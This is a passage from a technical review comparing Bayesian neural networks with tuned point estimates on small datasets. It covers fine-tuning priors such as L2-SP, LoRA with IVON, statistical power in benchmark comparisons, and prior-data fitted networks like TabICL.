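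Raina and Schmah were mainly interested in recognising unfamiliar inputs. They showed the trained networks digits mixed with images from four other collections, containing clothes, Japanese characters, letters in various fonts and handwriting from 50 alphabets. Each method scored every image on how unfamiliar it seemed. The AUC is the probability that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random digit, so guessing gives 50%.

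The simplest score is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many digits. Raina and Schmah introduced a more elaborate score that uses the outputs before the network converts them to probabilities. It compares the outputs for a new image with those for the nearest training images, overall and within each class. The Bayesian versions average over 500 draws of the weights. This table gives the AUC averaged over the four collections.

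| Training digits | Entropy, ordinary | Entropy, Bayesian | Neighbours, ordinary | Neighbours, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 46.8% | 85.8% | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| 1,000 | 73.3% | 91.8% | 87.0% | 93.8% |
| 5,000 | 79.4% | 95.6% | 94.0% | 96.4% |

With 500 digits and the entropy score, the ordinary network did slightly worse than guessing, largely because it was more confident about characters from other alphabets than about digits. The Bayesian network did 39 points better. With the neighbour score, the Bayesian network's advantage fell to between five and six points. A simpler neighbour score, which ignores the classes, gave the ordinary network 86.0%, about the same as the Bayesian network achieved with the entropy score. Using a single network's outputs differently therefore provided most of the improvement that averaging brought to the entropy score.

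The remaining advantage of five or six points is still useful, and it is the kind of benefit weight uncertainty should bring. Mean-field posteriors give less uncertain predictions on unfamiliar inputs than exact posteriors would, but these results suggest that their predictions can still be more uncertain than those of a point estimate trained without a penalty.

### Stopping the comparison too early

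*Bayesian Topological Convolutional Neural Nets* (Harkins Dayton, Schizas and colleagues, 2025) compares an ordinary convolutional network with one whose final, fully connected layers had distributions over their weights. The researchers reduced the training set of USPS, a collection of 9,298 small images of digits from mail, to 75%, 50% and 25%. They also tested both versions with special convolutional filters, some of which were fixed in advance to respond to edges and lines at different angles, patterns common in natural images. One further version added a penalty for giving very different outputs to similar images.

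All the networks used the same settings, and Harkins Dayton and colleagues averaged ten runs of each. The Bayesian networks were more accurate and better calibrated than the others when the training set was small. Those with special filters generally did best, especially when trained on a quarter of the data.

The comparison took place after ten passes through the training set. On the full dataset, test loss levelled off after about ten passes for the Bayesian networks and about 15 for the ordinary networks, so stopping at ten cut the ordinary networks' training short. If the batch size stayed the same, ten passes through a quarter of the data also meant a quarter as many training steps, which would leave the slower networks even further behind.

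A second experiment on blurred digits ran for 40 passes. On the full training set, the ordinary networks eventually caught up with the Bayesian ones in calibration. On the reduced sets, the Bayesian networks were still more accurate at the end of training, so slow training doesn't explain the whole difference. But by then the test loss of most networks had started to rise, which suggests overfitting. The KL term regularises the Bayesian layers, while the ordinary networks had no dropout or weight decay, so using the same settings for every network may not be fair.

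Any accurate assumption about the problem helps when the dataset is small, including the one built into the special filters. An ordinary network can use the same filters and the same penalty on similar images. Harkins Dayton and colleagues found that the special layers performed worse with distributions over their weights, so they used point estimates for those layers.

### How far a tuned penalty goes

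Research on image classification with few labels has had the same problem with baselines. In *Tune It or Don't Use It*, Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2021) noted that papers often compared new methods with networks left at their default settings. They assembled six small datasets, including medical and satellite images, and tuned every method on each one. Their baseline was an ordinary network with the standard classification loss, and they tuned only its learning rate, weight decay and batch size.

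This baseline outperformed seven of the eight specialised methods in the benchmark and was competitive with the eighth. All eight came from papers published between 2017 and 2021 that presented them as better ways to learn from little data. None of them learned a distribution over the weights, so the benchmark does not test variational inference directly. But it shows how large a gain can disappear when the baseline is properly tuned, and the point-estimate baselines in Bayesian papers are just as likely to be poorly tuned.

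Brigato and Mougiakakou took this further in *No Data Augmentation?* (2023). They chose the learning rate and weight decay together, using the overall size of the trained weights as a guide, and trained larger networks for longer. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, or 50 images per class, they reached 66.5% accuracy on a version of the test set without near-duplicates of training images, which matched the best published methods. The gain can't be attributed to weight decay alone because they made several changes, but the result still came from a single setting of the weights.

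Larger networks and longer training both helped this point estimate. Both are risky for a mean-field network with an ordinary KL term, which tends to fit the data worse as it gets wider. A fair test therefore has to tune network size and training time separately for each method. Most of the comparisons above gave both methods the same architecture, which can put either one at a disadvantage.

Tuning two methods equally also means giving them the same held-out data. If a method trains on 500 digits but chooses its prior with 10,000 others, the experiment does not represent someone who has only 500. The validation examples should come out of the 500 for both methods. A method that can set the strength of its prior from the training data, as the evidence framework does, then has an advantage because it can train on all 500. The usual design, with a separate validation set, does not show this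 advantage.

### How many repeats a comparison needs

With small training sets, the ranking of two methods can change from one random training set to the next. Suppose method A is one percentage point more accurate than method B on average, but the difference varies between training sets with a standard deviation of three points. The table gives the probability that B scores higher, assuming the differences follow a Gaussian distribution and the test set is large.

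| Training sets | A better by 1 point | A better by 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 16% |
| 5 | 23% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 15% | less than 0.1% |
| 30 | 3.4% | less than 0.1% |

A researcher would need about ten training sets for an 80% chance of detecting the three-point advantage at the usual 5% significance level, and more than 70 for the same chance of detecting the one-point advantage. Both methods should train on the same sets, because an unusually informative set then helps both, and much of its effect cancels in the difference between their results.

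A small test set adds more noise. Rasmussen's thesis recommends two experimental designs that account for variation in both the training and the test sets. In one of them, every training set comes with its own test cases. With $I$ training sets and $J$ test cases for each, the variance of the average difference is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{I} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{case}}^2}{IJ}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ is the standard deviation of the true difference between training sets, and $\sigma_{\text{case}}$ is the standard deviation of the difference between test cases. If exactly one of two classifiers is right on 10% of the cases, $\sigma_{\text{case}}$ is about 32 points. With $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ at three points and 50 test cases, a single repeat has a standard error of 5.4 points and ten repeats have one of 1.7.

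In the other design, all the training sets share one test set. This needs fewer labelled examples, but if its 50 cases happen to suit method A, they will suit it in every repeat. In the worst case, where the difference between the methods on each test case is the same for every training set, ten repeats still leave a standard error of 4.6 points.

The 20 random splits of the UCI datasets have a related problem. Two random training sets that each contain 90% of the data share, on average, 90% of their examples. The 20 results are therefore not independent, and dividing their standard deviation by $\sqrt{20}$ makes the average look more precise than it is. Nadeau and Bengio proposed a correction in *Inference for the Generalization Error* (2003), which multiplies the variance between splits by

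$$\frac{1}{k} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}$$

instead of $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of splits. For 20 splits with 10% of the data held out, the corrected standard error is 1.8 times the usual one. Adding more splits hardly helps, because even an unlimited number leaves a standard error of a third of the standard deviation between splits. On Yacht, where each test set has only about 31 boats, the differences between many published methods are probably smaller than this.

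Rasmussen's thesis concludes that small datasets are unsuitable for benchmarks because their results are too uncertain. Researchers can still study scarce data by drawing many small training sets from a large dataset. For example, the 60,000 MNIST training digits can be split into 600 separate sets of 100, and the 10,000 test digits are enough to score each trained network accurately. Such a study can measure a method's average effect at 100 examples to within a fraction of a percentage point.

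When a paper compares many methods at once, luck has more influence on which one looks best. If five methods are equally good and their results vary independently between repeats with a standard deviation of three points, the method with the best average over ten repeats will typically appear about 1.1 points better than the average of all five. A paper that highlights the best entry in each row of a table therefore often highlights noise.

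By these standards, the eight-point gap that Raina and Schmah found with 500 digits is probably not an accident of sampling, although they report only one accuracy for each method. The 0.9-point gap with 5,000 digits is less certain. If they used the standard test set, it amounts to 91 of the 10,000 test images. That is more than test noise would explain, but variation between training runs could account for some of it.

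Repeating an experiment on one dataset also can't show whether the result holds for other problems. If two methods are equally likely to win on any dataset, a given one will win on five out of five datasets about 3% of the time, and on at least four about 19% of the time. Winning on four out of five datasets is therefore weak evidence of a general advantage, even if each result is precise.

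## Comparisons for networks that are already pre-trained

Most people with 500 labelled images now download a large network pre-trained on a much larger collection and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on their own images, instead of training one from scratch. A Bayesian can then centre the prior on the pre-trained weights instead of on zero, but an L2 penalty can also pull a point estimate towards those weights. Averaging over weights therefore has to improve on a point estimate that already benefits from a good prior.

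### Pulling towards the pre-trained weights

In image classification, fine-tuning usually begins with a new last layer, because the new task has different classes. Training then continues from the pre-trained weights, often with an ordinary L2 penalty. That penalty pulls every weight towards zero, and so away from what the network has learned. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, recommend a penalty called L2-SP, for "starting point":

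$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\|w - w^0\|^2 + \frac{\beta}{2}\|v\|^2$$

Here $w^0$ is the vector of pre-trained weights, $w$ contains their current values, and $v$ contains the weights of the new layer. Training with this penalty finds the MAP weights under a Gaussian prior centred on $w^0$.

In the one-weight model with unit noise, the estimate becomes $(n\bar y + \alpha w^0)/(n + \alpha)$, and its expected squared error is

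$$\frac{n + \alpha^2 (w - w^0)^2}{(n+\alpha)^2}$$

Suppose the true weight is 2, pre-training gave 1.8, and there are two examples. With $\alpha = 1$, a penalty centred on zero has an error of 0.67, worse than the plain average's 0.5. The same penalty centred on 1.8 has an error of 0.23. With $\alpha = 10$ the error falls to 0.042, and the plain average would need 24 examples to match it. But if pre-training had given 0, the error with $\alpha = 10$ would be 2.8. The right penalty strength depends on how closely the two tasks are related. As before, averaging would not change this estimate.

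Li and colleagues compared the two penalties on a ResNet-101. They chose the strengths by cross-validation and averaged five runs.

| Target task | Training images per class | Accuracy, L2 | Accuracy, L2-SP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 80 | 79.6% | 84.2% |
| Dog breeds | 100 | 81.4% | 85.1% |
| Objects (Caltech 256) | 30 | 81.5% | 83.5% |
| Objects (Caltech 256) | 60 | 85.3% | 86.4% |

On Caltech 256, halving the number of images nearly doubled the benefit of L2-SP. It added less than 1% to the computation of a training step. It also preserved far more of the original features. After fine-tuning on indoor scenes, the network's accuracy on its original task fell by 24 points with ordinary L2 and by 5 points with L2-SP.

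An L1 version of the penalty, which should leave many weights exactly at their pre-trained values, performed rather poorly. Li and colleagues attribute this to the optimiser, because the L1 penalty has a kink at the point where training starts. They also tried giving each weight its own penalty strength, based on how much the weight mattered for the original task, and found no significant difference from a single shared strength.

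*Learning the Regularization Strength for Deep Fine-Tuning via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective* (2024) lists a third option, a Gaussian prior whose mean is also the pre-trained weights. Its covariance is learned from the original task and reflects how far the weights can safely move in each direction.

### How much of the gain came from averaging

Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Train Your Loss*, proposed the third kind of prior. Their method has three steps:

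1. Continue pre-training for a while, record the weights along the way, and fit a Gaussian to them. Its covariance combines a separate variance for each weight with a few directions in which many weights vary together.
2. Multiply the covariance by a factor chosen on held-out data, because the new task differs from the old one. Too small a factor did much more harm than too large a one.
3. Use the result as the prior for the new task, and either find the most probable weights or sample from the posterior and average ten networks.

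The comparison uses a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet without labels. The table gives its test error on CIFAR-10. The ensemble consists of ten networks fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

| Training images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Ensemble | Learned prior, point estimate | Learned prior, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.6% | 81.3% | 75.9% | 73.8% |
| 100 | 61.0% | 57.0% | 49.3% | 43.1% |
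| 1,000 | 36.8% | 32.3% | 26.8% | 21.6% |
| 10,000 | 10.9% | 9.4% | 8.9% | 7.8% |
| 50,000 | 4.4% | 4.6% | 4.2% | 4.0% |

With 1,000 images, the learned prior lowered the error by 10 points and averaging lowered it by another 5. Interpolating between the rows suggests that ordinary fine-tuning would need about 2,700 images to match the averaged network. The prior lowered the error more than averaging did with 500 flower photographs (3.5 points versus 1.0), but less with 1,000 pet photographs (1.1 versus 2.5).

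Two details make the averaging gain harder to interpret. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tuned the sampler's temperature between 1 and 0.00000001, so some of the posteriors may have been extremely cold. They also did not build an ensemble of networks trained with the learned prior. With 1,000 images, ensembling lowered the error of ordinary fine-tuning by 4.5 points, almost as much as posterior averaging lowered the error under the learned prior. An ensemble with that prior might therefore have done as well as posterior averaging.

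The baseline was a bigger problem. In *Transfer Learning with Informative Priors*, Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2024) repeated the point-estimate comparisons and tuned every method separately at every training set size. For each of three random training sets, they took the validation images from the $n$ available examples, then retrained on all $n$ with the best settings. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, ordinary fine-tuning of a single network with an L2 penalty had an error of 19.1% instead of 36.8%. This was lower than the 21.6% that Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues had reported for the full Bayesian average. With 100 images, the single network's error was 43.8%, about the same as the Bayesian average's 43.1%.

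Harvey and colleagues used the same pre-trained weights as the original study, and another group had independently reached about 80% accuracy in a similar setting. Harvey and colleagues found two faults in the released code, which scaled the two parts of the covariance differently and applied ordinary weight decay on top of the learned prior. But their best guess is that the difference in results came from tuning the baseline properly.

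The table gives the accuracy of their three point estimates.

| Dataset | Training images | L2 | L2-SP | Learned covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 56.2% | 56.7% | 58.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 80.9% | 81.9% | 83.5% |
| Flowers | 510 | 78.9% | 79.1% | 77.9% |
| Pets | 370 | 54.8% | 55.5% | 57.4% |
| Aircraft | 1,000 | 40.6% | 51.3% | 50.9% |
| Aircraft | 5,000 | 85.7% | 85.9% | 84.2% |

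Centring the prior on the pre-trained weights helped a lot on aircraft with 10 images for each of the 100 classes, but not with 50. Elsewhere it helped by a point or less. The learned covariance added up to two points on CIFAR-10 and pets, and nothing on the other two. On a fifth dataset, of skin lesions, all three methods scored within about a point of each other.

With a single image per class, the informed priors could do worse than ordinary L2. On 37 pet photographs, accuracy was 17.3% with ordinary L2 and about 7% with either informed prior. The tuning procedure left only about seven of them for validation, so it may have chosen poor regularization strengths. Harvey and colleagues later used the reweighted variational objective described earlier to set the strength of L2-SP without a validation set, which is most useful when there are so few images.

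None of these experiments measured what averaging would add to a properly tuned learned prior. Špendl and Pirc tried to measure this on the flower photographs in their replication, *Easy Bayesian Transfer Learning with Informative Priors*. They confirmed that a learned prior beats one that is not learned, but could not reproduce the benefit of Bayesian averaging compared with a point estimate. This is only mild evidence against averaging, because the original gain on flowers was about one point with 500 images and less than half a point with 1,000.

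### Variational inference on half a training set

Kim (2026), in *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, tested variational inference on two larger pre-trained networks, a ResNet-101 with 43 million weights and a vision transformer with 305 million. Kim centred the prior on the pre-trained weights and gave every weight an independent Gaussian distribution.

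The study compares standard variational inference with a new method based on scores. A score is the slope of a distribution's log-density at a weight setting $w$. For a Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $v$, the score is $-(w-m)/v$, a straight line that crosses zero at the mean and is steeper when the variance is small. Calculating the posterior's score doesn't require the marginal likelihood, because the marginal likelihood doesn't depend on $w$.

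At each step $t$, the method draws weights from the current distribution $q_t$ and chooses the next distribution $q$ to minimise the average of

$$\|\nabla \log q(w) - \nabla \log p(w \mid D)\|^2 + a_t\,\|\nabla \log q(w) - \nabla \log q_t(w)\|^2$$

The first term matches the slopes of $q$ to those of the posterior. The second stops $q$ from changing too abruptly, and its weight $a_t$ rises from zero towards one during training. A step on the ResNet took 0.33 seconds, compared with 0.25 for standard variational inference and 0.13 for a point estimate.

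Kim trained on a random half of each dataset's official training images and kept the other half for validation. The datasets contain pets, flowers, aircraft and textures. These are the test errors, averaged over five runs:

| Network and dataset | Point estimate | MC dropout | Langevin sampling | Laplace | Standard variational | Score-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, pets | 9.6% | 9.5% | 9.4% | 10.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
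| ResNet, flowers | 15.0% | 14.0% | 13.5% | 13.8% | 12.7% | 12.0% |
| ResNet, aircraft | 48.0% | 46.0% | 47.5% | 46.0% | 45.4% | 44.2% |
| ResNet, textures | 38.2% | 35.9% | 36.1% | 36.3% | 35.0% | 34.5% |
| Transformer, pets | 8.1% | 8.3% | 8.6% | 8.6% | 7.9% | 7.7% |
| Transformer, flowers | 12.5% | 13.2% | 12.9% | 13.5% | 12.7% | 12.0% |
| Transformer, aircraft | 54.3% | 53.2% | 52.9% | 53.6% | 53.0% | 52.3% |
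| Transformer, textures | 34.1% | 33.8% | 33.4% | 33.9% | 32.8% | 32.5% |

On the ResNet, standard variational inference lowered the error by 0.5 to 3.2 points. On the transformer, it lowered the error by about 1.3 points on aircraft and textures, hardly at all on pets, and not at all on flowers. The score-based method had the lowest error in every row, but its lead over standard variational inference was small. On flowers with the ResNet, the lead was 0.6 points, while each method's results varied by about a point between runs.

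The score-based method was also better calibrated than standard variational inference throughout, and had a better NLL. MC dropout had the best NLL in two of the eight cases. Kim reports neither measure for the point estimate, so we cannot tell from the study whether averaging improved the predicted probabilities.

The comparison with the point estimate has other weaknesses. Kim does not say what penalty, if any, the point estimate had, and there is no L2-SP baseline. The likelihood has a temperature of 0.000001, which counts each training image a million times if the loss in Kim's formula is a total over the images, or about 2,000 times if it is an average over about 500 images. Either way, the posterior is far sharper than Bayes' rule gives, and the prior has almost no influence. The improvement could come from averaging, from noise in the weights during training or from different optimiser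 settings. Predicting with the mean weights alone would have helped to separate these explanations.

Holding out half of the images for validation also leaves few for training when labels are scarce. The official training set for flowers has 1,020 images, so Kim's networks learned from 510. Harvey and colleagues used a fifth of the images to choose settings for a smaller network, a ResNet-50, then trained it on all 1,020 with an ordinary L2 penalty. Its error was 12.1%, about the same as Kim's best result. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different pre-trained weights, but it suggests that training on the validation images may reduce error about as much as using the best Bayesian method in the table.

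Kim also trained a network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units, the size used earlier to illustrate the limit on the KL term, from scratch on between 60 and 59,400 MNIST digits. The two variational methods had similar test errors, and the score-based one was better calibrated. Kim did not include a point estimate in these runs, and used all the remaining training digits to decide when to stop, so the network trained on 60 digits had 59,940 for validation.

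### Low-rank adaptation of language models

Language models can have billions of weights, and people usually fine-tune them by adjusting far fewer numbers. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each pre-trained weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

$$W = W_0 + c\,BA$$

The matrix $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $c$ is a fixed scale. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank $r$ of 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Training starts with $B$ at zero, so the network initially behaves exactly like the pre-trained one.

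An ordinary L2 penalty on $A$ and $B$ therefore pulls the model towards its pre-trained weights, as L2-SP does. It also acts partly like an L1 penalty. If $A$ and $B$ are single numbers $a$ and $b$ with product $m$, the smallest value of $(a^2 + b^2)/2$ is $|m|$. For matrices with a given product $BA$, the smallest value of half the sum of their squared entries is the sum of the singular values of $BA$, which measure how strongly the change acts in each of its independent directions. The penalty can remove some of these directions completely.

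Several methods put a distribution over the LoRA matrices. Laplace-LoRA trains them normally and then fits a Gaussian around the result. Chen points out that this needs more memory and an extra pass through the data to measure the curvature. BLoB adapts Bayes by Backprop and learns a mean and a spread for each entry of $A$ during training. IVON-LoRA replaces the usual optimiser with IVON. MC dropout and ensembles also work, and an ensemble needs to store only the small matrices for each member.

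Chen used IVON-LoRA on a model with three billion parameters in the audio experiment described earlier. The model answered multiple-choice questions about whale and dolphin calls, the timing of sounds in short clips, and more complicated everyday recordings. The baseline used AdamW. "IVON, mean" predicts with the mean weights, and "IVON, averaged" averages the predictions from eight draws of the weights. The results are averages over ten runs, with calibration error in percentage points.

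| Questions | Training examples | Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marine mammals | 700 | AdamW | 88.6% | 9.7 | 0.52 |
| | | IVON, mean | 89.0% | 7.4 | 0.39 |
| | | IVON, averaged | 88.9% | 6.6 | 0.36 |
| Timing | 1,000 | AdamW | 67.4% | 26.2 | 1.42 |
| | | IVON, mean | 67.2% | 18.6 | 1.09 |
| | | IVON, averaged | 67.2% | 15.6 | 0.99 |
| Complex scenes | 6,400 | AdamW | 84.2% | 12.7 | 0.71 |
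| | | IVON, mean | 85.0% | 9.1 | 0.55 |
| | | IVON, averaged | 85.0% | 7.9 | 0.51 |

Accuracy was practically the same on the two smaller sets. On the marine-mammal questions, IVON's lead was about one question out of 200. Each model trained on all three sets together, so even the first result does not show what happens with only 700 examples.

The probabilities improved much more. Across all the questions, the NLL fell from 0.87 with AdamW to 0.67 with IVON's mean weights and 0.61 with averaging. About three quarters of the improvement in both NLL and calibration error came from replacing AdamW's weights with IVON's mean, which is also a single setting of the weights. The rest came from averaging, which needed enough draws to help. With four or fewer draws, accuracy could be lower than with the mean alone.

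Better probabilities are useful when a model can decline to answer. Suppose a model answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, set so that at most 5% of its answers are wrong. The AdamW model could then answer 42% of the questions, the model with IVON's mean weights 56%, and the averaged model 58%.

The AdamW baseline had no weight decay, and neither method used dropout. Given the earlier results on penalties and calibration, a tuned penalty might have given much of the same improvement as IVON's mean weights.

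### A prior written by a language model

Prior knowledge can also come from sources other than pre-trained weights. In *Weight-Space Programming for Materials Science*, Alvi and Arróyave (2026) asked language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, to write out every weight of a small network that predicts a property of a material. The network had one hidden layer of 16 ReLU units. The prompt named the property and the inputs, such as the fraction of each element in an alloy, but included no measurements. The goal was to rank candidate materials, so Alvi and Arróyave measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and about 0 for a random one.

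One comparison combined the written networks with Bayesian neural networks on six tasks, using 10 or 20 labelled examples. HMC with its usual prior had an average rank correlation of 0.45. Centring the prior over the weights on the written network gave HMC a better-informed prior but lowered the average correlation to 0.21.

Alvi and Arróyave explain that the written networks use a few hidden units with large weights and leave the others at zero. On the alloy tasks, a typical network used only five or six of its 16 units. A prior with unit variance around such a network holds the unused units near zero, so they can do little to help fit the data. The sampler may also have contributed, because the correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.40 when they started HMC at the written weights without changing the prior. The starting point does not affect the results of a sampler that has run for long enough,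 so these chains had probably not fully explored the posterior.

The same knowledge helped when applied to the network's output. Alvi and Arróyave kept the written network fixed as a first guess and trained a second network to predict the remaining error. With MC dropout, this raised the rank correlation from 0.54 to 0.65 and helped in 22 of 24 comparisons. With a Gaussian process, the correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.69. The first guess shifts the predictions without restricting the second network's weights.

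Prior knowledge saved far more data in these tests than averaging has in most others. On five sets of alloy measurements, a Gaussian process with five labels had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the written network and 0.35 without it. Without the network, the process needed about 50 labels to reach 0.69. But the written network ranked the alloys about as well with no labels, and it stopped helping the Gaussian process after the first tens of labels.

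These experiments also include a small, fairly clean test of averaging. The first guess is $a\,m(x) + b$, where $m$ is the written network's output. Alvi and Arróyave either chose the single pair of values for $a$ and $b$ with the highest marginal likelihood or averaged over the posterior of $a$ and $b$.

| Labels | Treatment of $a$ and $b$ | Rank correlation | True values inside the 95% interval | NLL |
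|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Single best values | 0.66 | 75% | 7.63 |
| 5 | Averaged | 0.68 | 79% | 7.39 |
| 20 | Single best values | 0.69 | 67% | 8.42 |
| 20 | Averaged | 0.70 | 69% | 7.87 |

Averaging over just two numbers improved every measure a little, but the intervals were still much too narrow, so most of the overconfidence must have come from elsewhere in the model.

### Networks that output the average directly

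Priors on functions may be easier to get right than priors on weights, and a method can average over functions without storing a distribution over weights. Prior-data fitted networks do this for tabular data. The best known is TabPFN, and TabICL is a more recent example. Before it is used on real data, such a network trains on a huge number of artificial datasets drawn from a prior over possible relationships. To make a prediction, it takes the user's whole training table and a new row, and outputs a predictive distribution for that row's target value. Its weights stay fixed during this step, so the user has no penalty strength to tune on a few examples.

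The training objective is the ordinary NLL, averaged over the artificial datasets. The earlier example of a patient whose predicted probability of disease was 90% under setting A and 20% under setting B shows why this produces Bayesian predictions. If a simulator picks A or B with equal probability, then generates a training set and a new patient, A is the true setting for 75% of the simulated training sets identical to the real one. In those simulations, 72.5% of the new patients have the disease. A network that minimises NLL therefore predicts 72.5%, the Bayesian average, without calculating a posterior.

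In general, the network's extra NLL is its average KL divergence from the exact Bayesian prediction, so the loss is lowest only if the network reproduces that prediction.

Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, measured how close such networks come to the exact Bayesian answer. They generated labels from a small Bayesian neural network with two hidden layers of 16 units, so that they could approximate the exact answer by sampling. The inputs were either Gaussian numbers or realistic artificial tables with mixed and correlated columns. They trained a large TabICL network on these priors and compared it with 24 sampling chains run separately for each dataset.

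The network matched the sampled reference very closely. The reference was slightly better, and the gap depended on which dataset sizes had been common in training. The network did worst on small tables when all sizes were equally likely, and worst on large tables when small ones were more common. For someone with 50 rows, a network trained on many tables of about that size is therefore the better choice.

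This is stronger evidence of good approximate averaging than we have for mean-field networks. But approximation error isn't the only source of loss on real data. Even the exact Bayesian average makes errors when there are too few examples to identify the true relationship, and a better network can't remove those errors. Real tables may also follow relationships that the artificial prior makes unlikely or impossible.

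Hülskamp and colleagues also found that separately trained networks disagreed, even with more training or larger models. Averaging their outputs removes the part of the error that the networks do not share. Suppose the exact probability is 70% and two networks predict 60% and 80%. The KL divergences from the exact probability are 0.022 and 0.028 nats, but the average prediction is exactly right. If both networks had predicted 60%, averaging would not have helped.

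Three ways of averaging over the weights of TabICLv2 were then tested on 30 real classification datasets, using 1,000 or 10,000 training rows. Ensembles of independently trained networks consistently improved the predictions. Variational inference with IVON and sampling around trained networks added little. One likely reason is that these networks were trained on practically unlimited artificial data, so a posterior over their weights should be very narrow around each solution. The useful uncertainty is about the user's small table, and the network's output already includes it.
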